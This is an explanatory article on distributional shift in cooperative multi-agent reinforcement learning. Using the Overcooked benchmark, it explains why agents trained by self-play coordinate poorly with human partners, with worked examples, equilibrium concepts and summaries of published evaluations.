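# Why agents trained by self-play fail with human partners: distributional shift in Overcooked

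## Self-play, shared rewards and the Overcooked kitchen

Self-play trains an agent by having it play only with or against a copy of its current self. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent after each batch of games, and the copy changes with it. Self-play and close variants of it have produced programs that perform well against human experts in the competitive games Go, StarCraft and Dota. In cooperative games, where the players share one score, an agent that works very well with its copy often works badly with a person.

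Much of the evidence on this weakness comes from a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a 2016 video game by Ghost Town Games in which players run a kitchen together. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this version because existing test environments weren't designed to make coordination hard, and they wanted one in which the learning algorithms of the time would still work. It has since become a standard test of zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner never met before. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report that over 700 papers use it for this purpose.

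### The rules of the game

Two cooks share a small grid, and each takes one action per timestep of the game. Each square is either floor or holds a counter, a pot, a serving point, or a dispenser that never runs out of onions or dishes. The cooks make only onion soup. A cook takes an onion from a dispenser, carries it to a pot and drops it in. Once the pot holds three onions, the soup cooks for 20 timesteps. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving point. Each delivery earns 20 points, and both players receive the full 20.

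At every timestep a cook has six actions: up, down, left, right, do nothing, and "interact". The effect of "interact" depends on the square the cook is facing. At a dispenser the cook picks up an onion or a dish, at a pot the cook drops the onion in, and at an empty counter the cook puts down whatever they are holding. An episode lasts 400 timesteps, and the score is the points the pair has earned by then.

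The smallest kitchen, Cramped Room, looks like this in the text maps of CoGrid, a software library that includes a version of the game:

```
CCUCC
O   O
C   C
C=C@C
```

U is the pot, O an onion dispenser, = the dishes, @ the serving point and C a counter. The six blank squares are floor, shared by two cooks. A cook on the upper left floor square, facing the left-hand onions, uses "interact" to pick up an onion, "right" to move under the pot, "up" to face it and "interact" to drop the onion in. "Left" then brings the cook back to the dispenser, so each onion takes about five timesteps. By this count, a lone cook who wastes no moves needs roughly 40 timesteps per soup, including 20 for cooking, and can make about ten soups in an episode, worth 200 points.

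A second cook can speed this up, for instance by standing ready with a dish while the first fetches the next onion. But only one floor square touches the pot, so a cook who has just used the pot has to move out of the other's way. One pot can make at most 20 soups in 400 timesteps, so no pair can score more than 400 points in this kitchen.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because later versions of the game use different settings. In CoGrid's *Overcooked*, cooking takes 30 timesteps instead of 20, and Zhang and colleagues gave their human players episodes of 200 timesteps instead of 400.

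### The five kitchens

To coordinate in this game, the cooks have to move around each other without colliding and divide the work sensibly. Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens that put different weight on each demand.

The main difficulty in Cramped Room is movement. Both cooks can reach everything, and almost any division of labour works, but the space is so tight that they easily bump into each other.

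Coordination Ring is also about movement, with a choice that the pair must get right together:

```
CCCUC
C   U
= C C
O   C
CO@CC
```

The floor forms a loop one square wide around a single counter. Onions and dishes are at the bottom left and the two pots at the top right, so the cooks must keep travelling between those corners. Two cooks who walk towards each other cannot pass, so one has to back up or both have to go round in the same direction.

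The Asymmetric Advantages layout removes collisions and tests strategy. The cooks work in separate areas but can both reach the same two pots. Each area has its own onions, dishes and serving point, so either cook could make soup alone. *MARS-RA* (2026) describes the left-hand cook as far from the onions and close to the serving point, and the right-hand cook as the reverse. A pair can take advantage of this by having the right-hand cook load the pots and the left-hand cook serve.

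In Forced Coordination, a counter again separates the cooks, but here neither can deliver a soup alone. Only one cook can reach the onions, and only the other can reach the pots and the serving point. The first cook has to pass every onion across the counter, and the pair can't keep scoring if that cook stops.

Counter Circuit is a larger ring around a long central table, with the pots, onions, dishes and serving point spread over its four sides. Carrying onions all the way round is slow, and the cooks often block each other on the narrow path. The better plan, which Carroll and colleagues call non-obvious, is for one cook to set onions on the table and the other to pick them up from the far side, but it works only if the second cook is there to take them.

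These kitchens are not equally good tests. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a benchmark of training methods for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, compared plain self-play with six more elaborate methods in four of the five kitchens (all but Cramped Room). In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods performed about equally, and self-play did well. *ZSC-Eval* attributes this to players sharing few resources in some layouts, which leaves fewer ways of cooperating to learn. Success in only those two kitchens is therefore weak evidence that a method works with unfamiliar partners. The five kitchens are still the usual test set, and Zhang and colleagues still report results on them.

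### States, policies and returns

At one moment in Cramped Room, the pot might hold two onions while the left-hand cook carries a third and the right-hand cook stands empty-handed near the dishes. A state is a full description of such a moment: where each cook stands and faces, what each is holding, what lies on the counters, what is in the pot and how long it has cooked. Both cooks choose an action at the same time, and the two actions together determine the next state.

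A policy, written π, is the rule a player uses to choose an action in each situation. It may specify a single action or assign probabilities to the six actions. In the frozen moment, a sensible policy would have the right-hand cook fetch a dish, since the soup is about to start cooking.

Once both players have a policy, the game can run from start to finish, and the pair will earn some number of points. The return of the pair is the total that it can expect:

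J(π1, π2) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r₄₀₀]

Here rₜ is the reward at timestep t, and E is the average over the game's randomness, which comes mainly from policies that choose actions at random. During training, researchers usually discount later rewards. Carroll and colleagues used a factor of 0.99 per timestep, so a soup delivered 100 timesteps from now counts about 37% as much as one delivered immediately. The scores they report are undiscounted totals.

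J has two arguments, and this matters for everything that follows: a policy has no score of its own, only a score with a particular partner. Suppose that just three policies exist. Onions only ever carries onions to the pot. Dishes only ever dishes up the soup and serves it. Switcher carries onions until the pot is full and then goes for a dish. With invented numbers, the returns might look like this:

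| | Onions | Dishes | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Onions** | 0 | 200 | 120 |
| **Dishes** | 200 | 0 | 140 |
| **Switcher** | 120 | 140 | 160 |

Two cooks who both play Onions fill the pot but never serve anything, so they score zero. The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. The best response to Onions is Dishes, which earns 200 points, and the best response to Switcher is another Switcher, which earns 160.

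The best response is also a fair baseline, because some partners are too weak for any agent to score highly with them. *ZSC-Eval* divides the return an agent earns with a partner by the return an approximate best response would earn with the same partner. By that measure, Switcher scores 120/200 = 0.6 with the Onions cook. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison by training a separate agent directly with the test partner and treating its score as the "gold standard".

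### What self-play maximises

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the aim of self-play as finding the pair of policies with the highest J(π1, π2), with one learner controlling both players during training. When the same policy fills both places, the aim becomes

π* = argmax J(π, π)

that is, the policy that earns the most with a copy of itself. In the table, this search looks only at the diagonal, where the entries are 0, 0 and 160, and it picks Switcher. That Switcher would earn only 120 with an Onions cook plays no part in the choice.

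Real policies are much more complex than these three. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network whose input shows which of the two cooks it controls, so a single network can follow a rule such as "fetch onions if you started on the left, fetch dishes if you started on the right". Two copies of it would split the work and earn the full 200.

There are too many such policies to list, so the search proceeds by trial and error. The network starts with more or less random moves and plays episodes with its copy. A reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then makes the actions that led to more reward than expected slightly more likely, and the process repeats. Random moves almost never produce a finished soup, so the algorithm would have no reward to learn from. Carroll and colleagues therefore added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion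 in the pot or picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and reduced them to zero over the course of training. The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but in these kitchens it finds policies that score very well when paired with themselves.

Overcooked is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same reward. Neither cook can gain at the other's expense, so neither has a reason to bluff, hoard or obstruct. Both also see the whole kitchen at all times, so when two capable cooks score badly, the cause is poor coordination rather than competing interests or hidden information. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) point out that with this full view, each player could in principle work out the best joint plan from the current state alone and carry out its own half. Two such players would fail only if they chose plans that were incompatible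 in that state.

### Imitated people and unfamiliar states

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model of a person instead. They usually make one by behaviour cloning, which means recording people as they play and using supervised learning to train a policy network to predict the action a person took in each state. With six possible actions, this is an ordinary classification problem. The training ignores the game's score, so the model copies what people did, including their detours and mistakes.

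Such a model can serve as an agent's training partner or as a human proxy, which stands in for a person in tests. The two uses need models built from separate recordings, since otherwise the agent would be tested with the same partner it had trained with.

Behaviour cloning and self-play are both vulnerable to distributional shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use. A behaviour-cloned agent is trained only on states that the recorded players reached. One odd move can take it to a state that appears in no recording, where its predictions are unreliable, and a bad prediction can take it even further from the recorded states.

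An agent trained by self-play faces distributional shift when a person becomes its partner. In training, its own policy controls both cooks, so every state it meets results from that policy. When a person controls the other cook, the rules, the kitchen and the agent's policy stay the same, but the pots fill in a different order, dishes turn up on counters where the agent's copy never left them, and the other cook stands in unexpected places. How much performance suffers depends on what the agent does in states that it rarely or never practised. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues' self-play agents stood waiting at one pot while their human partners filled the other.

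## The agent that waits at one pot

Carroll and colleagues report that their self-play agents used only the top pot in Asymmetric Advantages, while people used both. The agent ended up waiting for the human to deliver a soup from the top pot when the human had decided to fill the bottom one. An agent trained with a behaviour-cloned human model learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

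That is nearly all they report. The account comes from a short section on behaviour they noticed while watching the agents play, which they begin by saying that they "speculate". They saw similar behaviour with the human proxy and with real people. The case is best read as a qualitative observation, but from the layout of the kitchen we can work out how such a stall could happen and roughly how much it would hurt performance.

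### Who stands near what

In the symbols of the earlier maps, Asymmetric Advantages looks roughly like this:

```
CCCCCCCCC
O C@COC @
C   U   C
C   U   C
CCC=C=CCC
```

The two pots are one above the other in the wall between the cooks. The onions and serving points are placed as described in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), and the grid size, nine squares by five, comes from CoGrid. This layout is a sketch with approximate positions, and the walking times below apply to it.

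From the floor square beside the top pot, the right-hand cook turns up to take an onion and left to drop it in. This takes four timesteps per onion: "up", "interact", "left", "interact". The bottom pot is one step away and takes five. That difference may be why the agents settled on the top pot, though Carroll and colleagues offer no explanation.

The left-hand cook has to walk across the area and back for each onion, which takes nine timesteps for the top pot and eleven for the bottom one. But this cook can deliver a soup two timesteps after taking it out of either pot, while the right-hand cook needs five or six.

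### A reconstruction of the stall

Carroll and colleagues report the outcome but not the moves that led to it, so the sequence below is a reconstruction. It puts the agent on the right because the agent was waiting for the human to deliver. The agent takes one timestep per action and the human takes two, since people play more slowly.

| Timestep | Agent (right) | Human (left) | Top pot | Bottom pot |
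|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | drops in the third onion | carries an onion towards the bottom pot | starts cooking | empty |
| 3 | faces the top pot, holding another onion | still walking | cooking | empty |
| 6 | waits | drops in the first onion | cooking | 1 onion |
| 20 | waits | carries the second onion | soup ready | 1 onion |
| 28 | waits | drops in the second onion | soup ready | 2 onions |
| 50 | waits | drops in the third onion | soup ready | starts cooking |

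The agent has done nothing odd up to timestep 3. This would be good play if its partner on the left were a copy of itself, because the copy would arrive with a dish, take the soup at timestep 21 and serve it, and the agent would immediately add its next onion. But with this human as the partner, nobody collects the soup.

Instead of waiting, the agent could step down and put its onion in the bottom pot, which takes three actions, or serve the soup itself, which takes 14. *ToM2Vec* (2026) specifies that a cook can hold only one item and has to use it or put it down before picking up another. To serve the soup, the agent would therefore have to leave the onion on a counter, fetch a dish, take the soup and carry it to the far serving point. A policy that has only ever loaded the top pot for a partner who serves from it has had little practice at either task.

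Waiting longer doesn't help the agent, because its network receives only the current state and has no memory of earlier timesteps. While the agent holds an onion in front of a full pot, its preferred action is likely to stay the same. It could still get free by chance, because its policy assigns probabilities to actions and may sample an unlikely move.

The human's next move doesn't end the stall either if they keep filling the bottom pot. A player holding an onion cannot pick up soup, so the top pot stays full until the human finishes or abandons that plan and brings a dish to the top pot.

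A more flexible agent would notice that its partner was not serving and do the job alone. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of tests for groups of agents, includes a test of this ability in its own version of the kitchen, which uses tomatoes instead of onions. The partner is unhelpful, and the agent has to do everything itself.

Carroll and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a hypothetical failure in which the players' positions are swapped, so the human is on the side near the onions. One pot holds a finished soup, and the other still needs onions. The best plan is for the human to add an onion while the agent serves the soup. But the human is standing close to the dishes and seems about to pick one up. An agent that assumes its partner will play optimally ignores this and heads for its own dishes. Both cooks then have a dish for the same soup, and nobody has fetched the onion.

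### What the waiting costs

Before training their human models, Carroll and colleagues discarded recordings in which two people together had scored less than roughly what one person could score alone. For this kitchen, the cutoff was 280 points in about 1,200 timesteps, which is 14 soups, or one every 86 timesteps. This corresponds to 93 points in a 400-timestep episode.

This figure also gives a rough idea of how fast people play. In the sketch, a left-hand cook who fills and serves only the bottom pot needs 35 actions per soup on top of the 20 timesteps of cooking. At one action per timestep, each soup would take 55 timesteps. At two timesteps per action, it would take 90, which is close to 86. The slower pace fits Carroll and colleagues' remark that people move much more slowly than an optimal planner. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*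 (2024) hypothesizes that people played slowly because the game ran too fast for them to react between timesteps during recording.

With the human at this pace on the left and the agent at full speed on the right, four ways of working compare as follows:

| How the pair works | Timesteps per soup | Points per 400 timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| Human fills and serves the bottom pot, agent waits throughout | 90 | about 90 |
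| Human fills the bottom pot and serves from both, agent fills the top pot | 45 | about 180 |
| Agent fills the top pot, human serves, bottom pot stays empty | 31 | about 260 |
| Agent fills both pots, human serves | 16.5 | about 485 |

The third row shows the agent's own routine with a cooperative human. Each soup takes 31 timesteps, of which 20 are for cooking, 2 for the human to take the soup out, 1 for the agent to drop in the onion it already holds, and 8 for the agent to add two more. In the fourth row, the bottom pot needs 33 timesteps per soup because loading its onions takes slightly longer. The top pot can run on the same 33-timestep cycle, so the pair makes two soups per cycle. In each cycle, the agent needs 27 timesteps to load both pots and the human needs 26 to serve both soups, so both have time to spare.

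These rates are for steady play without mistakes and leave out the start of the episode. They are useful for comparing the routines, but not for predicting what real pairs would score.

If the stall lasts the whole episode, the pair earns no more than the human would alone. That is about 170 points less than with the agent's usual routine, and almost 400 less than with both pots used well. The second row shows a milder and perhaps more realistic case, in which the human fills the bottom pot and then serves whatever is ready. The agent refills its pot once per round but works for only 12 of every 90 timesteps.

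The human has good reason to fill the second pot. In the one-pot routine, the pot spends 20 of every 31 timesteps cooking, when neither cook can add anything, so a second pot is worth almost as much as the first. The team wastes time because the slow onion carrier fills the second pot while the fast one stands still.

### Collisions in Coordination Ring

Carroll and colleagues also describe a failure of movement in Coordination Ring, where they call the self-play agents "very headstrong". For each part of the task, the agents usually expected traffic to go in only one direction, clockwise or counterclockwise. People had no such preference. They often ran into the agent, and the collisions continued until the human gave way. Agents from population-based training did the same. In that method, a small group of agents train with one another, and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

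A cook carrying onions can go either way round the layout, because the corner with the pots is four steps from the corner with the onions in both directions. A self-play agent can do well with its copy by always going clockwise or always going counterclockwise, but a human can't know in advance which direction it takes.

Once the two cooks meet, the game's rules can keep them stuck. *Overcooked: A MARL Task*, a guide to the December 2023 version of the game's code, reports from its writer's own tests that when both cooks try to enter the same square, neither moves. Both are then where they were a timestep earlier, so an agent without memory is likely to try the same move again. Giving way is a nuisance for the human, because someone who has carried an onion halfway to the pots has two steps left, but six if they turn round.

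The behaviour-cloned human models had similar trouble and sometimes kept walking into the other cook, so Carroll and colleagues made them take a random action after three or more timesteps in the same position. A jam with one of these models could therefore end by chance, whereas a real person had to work out what was wrong and move.

The agent trained with a human model was more flexible. It tended to adapt to the human's choice of route when carrying onions, but when carrying a dish to the pots, it kept to the shorter path even if a human was in the way. This may be because giving way with a dish meant walking five steps to the pots instead of three, while both routes for onions were equally long.

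People also learned to work around the agents' habits. In Cramped Room, agents trained by self-play or population-based training always carried a finished soup right and then down to the serving point, even when a human blocked the way by standing in the top right corner. Going down first would have taken one extra action. People could learn during an episode to keep out of that corner. When the human adapts like this, the pair's score is a poor guide to the agent's flexibility.

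### How common the stall was, and what caused it

Carroll and colleagues don't say how many episodes contained the two-pot stall or how long it lasted. They trained self-play agents from five random starting points but don't report whether all five ignored the bottom pot. Some participants in the human study deliberately got in the agent's way, apparently to test it, which may account for some of the collisions. The researchers removed those episodes before comparing scores but don't say whether they also left them out of their qualitative observations.

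A more systematic check would deliberately put the agent in the awkward situation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) does this for Overcooked with unit tests, which place an agent in a chosen state or with a chosen partner where the right behaviour is unambiguous. No agent it tested scored above 65%, so mistakes in such situations were common, but the scores do not measure the two-pot case. A test for that case could start with a finished soup in the top pot, an empty bottom pot, an onion in the agent's hands and a partner who never serves from the top pot. The agent would pass if it used the bottom pot or served the soup itself within, say, 30 timesteps.

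The cause of the habit is harder to establish. If two copies of an agent each take one timestep per action, the one-pot routine in the sketch earns about 270 points per 400 timesteps, while a two-pot routine earns about 500. A perfect search would have found the two-pot routine, so the habit is at least partly a failure to learn the best strategy for self-play.

Other results from the same kitchen also suggest that the agents learned poorly. In one arrangement of starting positions, an agent paired with the human proxy outscored two agents playing together, which Carroll and colleagues took as a sign that the proxy's role was hard to learn by reinforcement learning. They say that training "does not work very well" when the positions are swapped, since even the agent trained with a human model left most of the hard work to that model.

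The agent that learned to use both pots had the same learning algorithm and kind of network as the self-play agent. It played only with itself for the first million timesteps, and then the human model gradually took over until it was the only partner at seven million. This suggests that the change of partner taught the agent to use the second pot. However, the small extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in a pot also faded out more slowly, over six million timesteps compared with 2.5 million for the self-play agent, and they may have encouraged it to use that pot as well.

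The two explanations can both be true. Imperfect learning could lead the agent to a one-pot routine, and self-play could then keep it there, because filling the bottom pot earns no deliveries while the copy serves only from the top. Researchers could separate the two by pairing people with a self-play agent that already uses both pots with its copy. If the agent still stood waiting when a human partner divided the work differently, a failure to learn about the second pot could not be the reason.

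## How self-play narrows what an agent can do

Carroll and colleagues observed that their self-play agents "became very specialized" during training. They report no measurement of this specialization, but it follows fairly directly from how self-play works.

### From random play to one routine

Early in training, the cooks move almost at random, so they put onions in both pots, leave dishes in odd places, and go into every corner of the kitchen. Eventually they finish a soup by luck, and the algorithm starts to favour the actions that led to it.

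A toy version of the two-pot kitchen shows what happens next. In each round, one cook loads a pot and the other walks to a pot with a dish, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. They score only if they choose the same pot. Suppose that the agent, by chance, favours the top pot 55% of the time in both roles. Loading the top pot then pays off in 55% of rounds and loading the bottom one in 45%. A simple learning rule multiplies the probability of each choice by how often it pays off, then rescales the two so that they add up to one. If p is the probability of choosing the top pot, each update gives

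p → p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top pot | 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% | 99.8% |

After five updates, the agent tries the bottom pot about once in 600 rounds. The top pot is no better than the bottom one here, and a starting value of 45% would have led to the opposite habit. PPO makes smaller and noisier updates than this rule. In the real kitchen, the serving cook can also see which pot is full, so the pressure to settle on one pot is weaker. But the feedback works the same way. Each copy gets more reward by fitting in with the other's habit, which strengthens the habit in both.

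A PPO agent explores only by sampling from its own action probabilities, so as its habit strengthens, it rarely tries other actions. Carroll and colleagues slowed this with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favours spreading probability over several actions. The bonus keeps individual actions somewhat random, but an alternative routine needs many unusual actions in a row. If one action in ten departs from the routine, five departures in a row occur about once in 100,000 attempts. Once the extra rewards have faded out, the agent also gets no reward for loading a pot that nobody serves from.

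Once the pair settles into a routine, it stops visiting most other states, so the agent's mistakes in them go uncorrected. Its behaviour there can even get worse, because the network uses the same weights in every state, and an update that improves the routine can also change its output elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* offers much the same hypothesis, that a policy has no incentive to explore further once it has found a good way to earn reward, and so fails when a partner brings it to a state it has never seen.

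### Only visited states affect the score

To make this precise, we need to say how often a pair visits each state. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define the average distribution of states that a single policy visits over T timesteps. With two cooks, the distribution depends on both policies:

d(π1, π2)(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(state at time t is s, given π1 and π2)

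In other words, d is the share of time that the pair can expect to spend in state s. If r(s) is the expected reward for one timestep in that state, the return is

J(π1, π2) = T · Σₛ d(π1, π2)(s) · r(s)

Self-play trains the agent on d(π, π), the distribution of states it reaches when its partner also follows its policy π. When the partner is a human who follows policy h, the states come from d(π, h) instead. The distributional shift is the difference between these two distributions.

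Suppose we change π only in states that two copies of it never reach together. J(π, π) stays the same because the copies still go through the same states and take the same actions, but J(π, h) may change a great deal. Self-play therefore constrains an agent's behaviour only in the states it reaches with its copy. If the policy is stochastic, most states have a small but non-zero probability, so they affect training only slightly. A mistake that loses 200 points in one episode out of 10,000 lowers the average score by 0.02 points.

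A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can earn more by changing their own policy alone. In a common-payoff game, the best possible pair is always a Nash equilibrium, because any change that helped either player would raise the shared score above its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium can also include very foolish behaviour.

Suppose one cook fills either the top or the bottom pot, and the other sees which pot is full and then either serves the soup or waits. In this invented example, soup from the top pot earns 20 points, soup from the bottom pot earns 22, and waiting earns nothing. The first cook always fills the top pot. The second serves from the top pot but would wait if the bottom pot were full. Together they score 20. If only the first cook switches to the bottom pot, the score falls to zero. If only the second cook learns to serve from the bottom pot, the score stays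 at 20, because that pot is never full. Neither cook can raise the score by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though they could score 22 if both changed and waiting beside a full pot makes no sense.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten defined in 1965, requires the two policies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points that normal play never reaches. Once the bottom pot is full, serving earns 22 points and waiting earns none, so a policy that waits there cannot be part of such an equilibrium. The encyclopedia article *Subgame Perfection* gives a competitive example, in which a company stays out of a market because it believes that the incumbent would fight. Fighting would not be the incumbent's best response, but nobody enters, so the incumbent never has to choose. The agent in the kitchen waits because it never had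 to learn a better response, not because it is making a threat.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) introduced a related idea, an equilibrium in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong elsewhere, and repeated play never exposes the error. A self-play network holds no explicit beliefs about its partner, but its actions suit a partner who behaves like its copy. Such a copy is a poor predictor of what people do. When Carroll and colleagues used self-play policies to predict human players' actions, the policies were often "confidently-incorrect". Some gave the human's actual action so little probability that the researchers had to set a minimum of 0.001 to avoid numerical errors.

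### Unfamiliar states and unexpected partners

Even a subgame-perfect policy could fail with a human, because its play from each state is sensible only if its partner follows the same equilibrium from there. So an agent can fail because it never encountered the current state in training, or because the state is familiar but its partner goes on to act differently than its training partner did.

Let V(s) be the expected number of points that two copies of the agent will earn from state s to the end of the episode. PPO learns an estimate of V during training and uses it to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. With a human partner, the true value of the same state may be much lower, because the human won't do what the copy would have done. The estimate has shaped the agent's action probabilities, so the agent still acts as if its partner were a copy, even though it doesn't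 use the estimate when it plays.

Gessler and colleagues built a small guessing game that isolates the problem of unseen states. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess correctly without agreeing on a code. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, and the agents did well with their own partners but failed with others. Each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs his own Alice used and had no reliable answer for the rest. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

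Overcooked agents can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues played Cramped Room with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, and left plates on several counters. The agents could still have carried out every step of making soup, but some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up again. Even agents trained with a human model did this, so self-play is not the only kind of training that leaves such gaps.

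The clearest evidence for the other problem, a partner who keeps acting differently than the agent expects, comes from an agent that plans instead of learning. Carroll and colleagues wrote a program that computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, carries out the first step, sees what its partner did and then plans again. It can do this from any state, so it has no gaps left by training. It still scored far worse with the human proxy than with itself, and far below a planner that knew how the proxy would act. The researchers thought much of the drop came from the planner expecting its partner to move optimally, when human play is much slower.

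The two-pot stall can involve both problems. While a soup cooks in the top pot and the bottom one is empty, the agent is in a familiar state, but the human fetches an onion when a copy of the agent would have fetched a dish. Once that onion is in the bottom pot, the agent may be in a state it has never seen.

Starting training episodes from unusual states, as Gessler and colleagues have tried, gives the agent practice in those states, but a copy of the agent still chooses the partner's actions. The agent needs to train with a different partner to learn that partners may not act as its copy does.

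### How small differences add up

A person doesn't need to play very differently from the copy to take the agent off its trained path. Suppose that at each timestep the human departs from what the copy would have done with probability ε. The chance that they haven't departed at all in t timesteps is (1 − ε)^t, so the chance of having left the trained path is

P(left the path by time t) = 1 − (1 − ε)^t

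With ε = 0.05, this is 64% after 20 timesteps and 95% after 60. An episode lasts 400.

If the copy also chooses at random, ε is the largest total variation distance between the copy's and the human's choices in any state. This distance is the lowest rate of disagreement we can get by pairing their random choices. For example, if the copy goes up 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, while the human goes up 60% of the time and right 40%, the distance is 30%. The formula then gives an upper limit on the chance of having left the path. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses this argument to limit the damage that a single training update can do, by comparing the old and new versions of a policy. If both players change, as they would if the agent kept learning during play, the combined chance of disagreement per timestep is α + β − αβ, where α and β are the chances for each player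 (*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization*, 2021).

We can now work out how many points the agent could lose. To keep the derivation simple, let the agent and its copy always take their likeliest action, so that their episodes always run the same way and they score rₜ points at timestep t. With the human, the game is identical until the first departure. The pair therefore scores the same rₜ with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. After a departure it might score nothing, but it can't score less than zero. Adding up all timesteps gives

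J(π, h) ≥ Σₜ rₜ · (1 − ε)^t

J(π, π) − J(π, h) ≤ Σₜ rₜ · [1 − (1 − ε)^t]

As an example, take a pair of copies that delivers a soup every 40 timesteps and earns 200 points in an episode:

| Chance of departure per timestep | Left the path by timestep 20 | By timestep 60 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 38 points |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 160 points |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | 197 points |

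With a departure rate of 5%, the formula guarantees only 3 of the 200 points, but this is the worst case, in which the pair never scores again after its first departure. The actual loss depends on how well the agent recovers.

Ross and colleagues make the same point about behaviour cloning. Suppose each timestep has a cost of at most 1, and a model makes mistakes at rate ε in the states that a demonstrator visits. Its extra cost over T timesteps can then be as high as T²ε. For some tasks the extra cost does grow this fast, because one mistake leads to more. But if a single mistake can add no more than u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the states that the model itself reaches.

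The same reasoning applies to a human partner. The value u is the largest loss one departure can cause if the copy takes over again immediately afterwards. At a rate of 5%, we would expect 20 departures in 400 timesteps. If the agent and its copy can always return to their routine within two timesteps, each departure loses about one point, and the total loss is at most about 20 points. If the agent freezes, a single departure can lose all the points that were left to earn. So u depends on how the agent plays off its trained path, which self-play does little to control.

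Real people depart from the path much more than 5% of the time. At the pace assumed for the human in the two-pot example, a person stands still for about half the timesteps. If the copy would have moved each time, ε is about 0.5, and the chance of leaving the path within five timesteps is 97%. Yet plain self-play did well with unfamiliar partners in two of the four kitchens that *ZSC-Eval* tested. Many departures are harmless. A brief pause often leads to the same state one timestep later, the network may handle a new state correctly because it resembles a familiar one, and a capable partner can keep scoring alone. A departure can even help if the human chooses a better action than the copy would have.

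### An early measurement outside Overcooked

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured how much agents depend on the partners they trained with. They trained two agents together, each with its own network, and repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired the first player from every run with the second player from every run and recorded each pair's average score over 100 episodes.

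The result is a table like the one for Onions, Dishes and Switcher. Its diagonal holds the scores of agents that trained together, and the other entries hold the scores of agents from separate runs, which later researchers call cross-play. Lanctot and colleagues named this a joint-policy correlation matrix and summarised it as the average proportional loss:

loss = (average on the diagonal − average off the diagonal) / average on the diagonal

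The experiments used three games on small grids in which each agent sees only part of the map. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfind, both score once each has reached its destination. The scores below are the sum of both players' points.

| Game and map | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
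|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The two averages for small3 give a loss of 61%, slightly less than the published figure.)

In laser tag, agents did much worse when paired with an unfamiliar agent trained the same way, and the drop in performance was larger on bigger maps and when more of the map was hidden. There was almost no drop in gathering and pathfind, presumably because those games need no coordination. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the drop in laser tag to between 5.5% and 15% by training agents against mixtures of other policies.

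These percentages don't carry over to Overcooked, because laser tag is partly competitive, its players can't see the whole map, and each agent trained with a separate network instead of a copy of itself. The measure also can't separate the two problems described above, since a low score with a stranger may come from unfamiliar states or from a partner who continues differently from the training partner. But it did show that an agent can score well with its training partner despite a serious weakness.

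### Unit tests in the kitchen

An average score can hide failures even when the test partners are new to the agent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* addresses this problem with unit tests, an idea from software engineering, where they check that a program handles specific awkward inputs. The researchers wrote tests for four new kitchens and varied details such as the cooks' positions, because these can change what a trained agent does. Each agent had 50 attempts.

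The tests fall into three groups. The researchers also ran them on models of human players to check that the tests were reasonable. One model was a planner that used hand-written rules, with settings fitted to human play, and the others were behaviour-cloned.

| What the test varies | Example | Planner passed | Behaviour-cloned models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | A finished soup is on a counter, and the agent should deliver it | 81% | 21% |
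| The partner | The agent is in its partner's way and should move | 74% | 45% |
| The partner, where memory helps | The partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over their tasks | 53% | 29% |

At its most capable settings, the planner passed 86%, 95% and 75% of the tests, so most of them can be passed. The behaviour-cloned models did especially badly in unusual states, as we would expect, because they learned only from states in the recordings.

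The tested agents had trained with models of people rather than with copies of themselves, and their networks had memory, so their low scores show that self-play isn't the only kind of training that leaves gaps. For comparison, the researchers measured each agent's average reward with 20 human models that it hadn't trained with.

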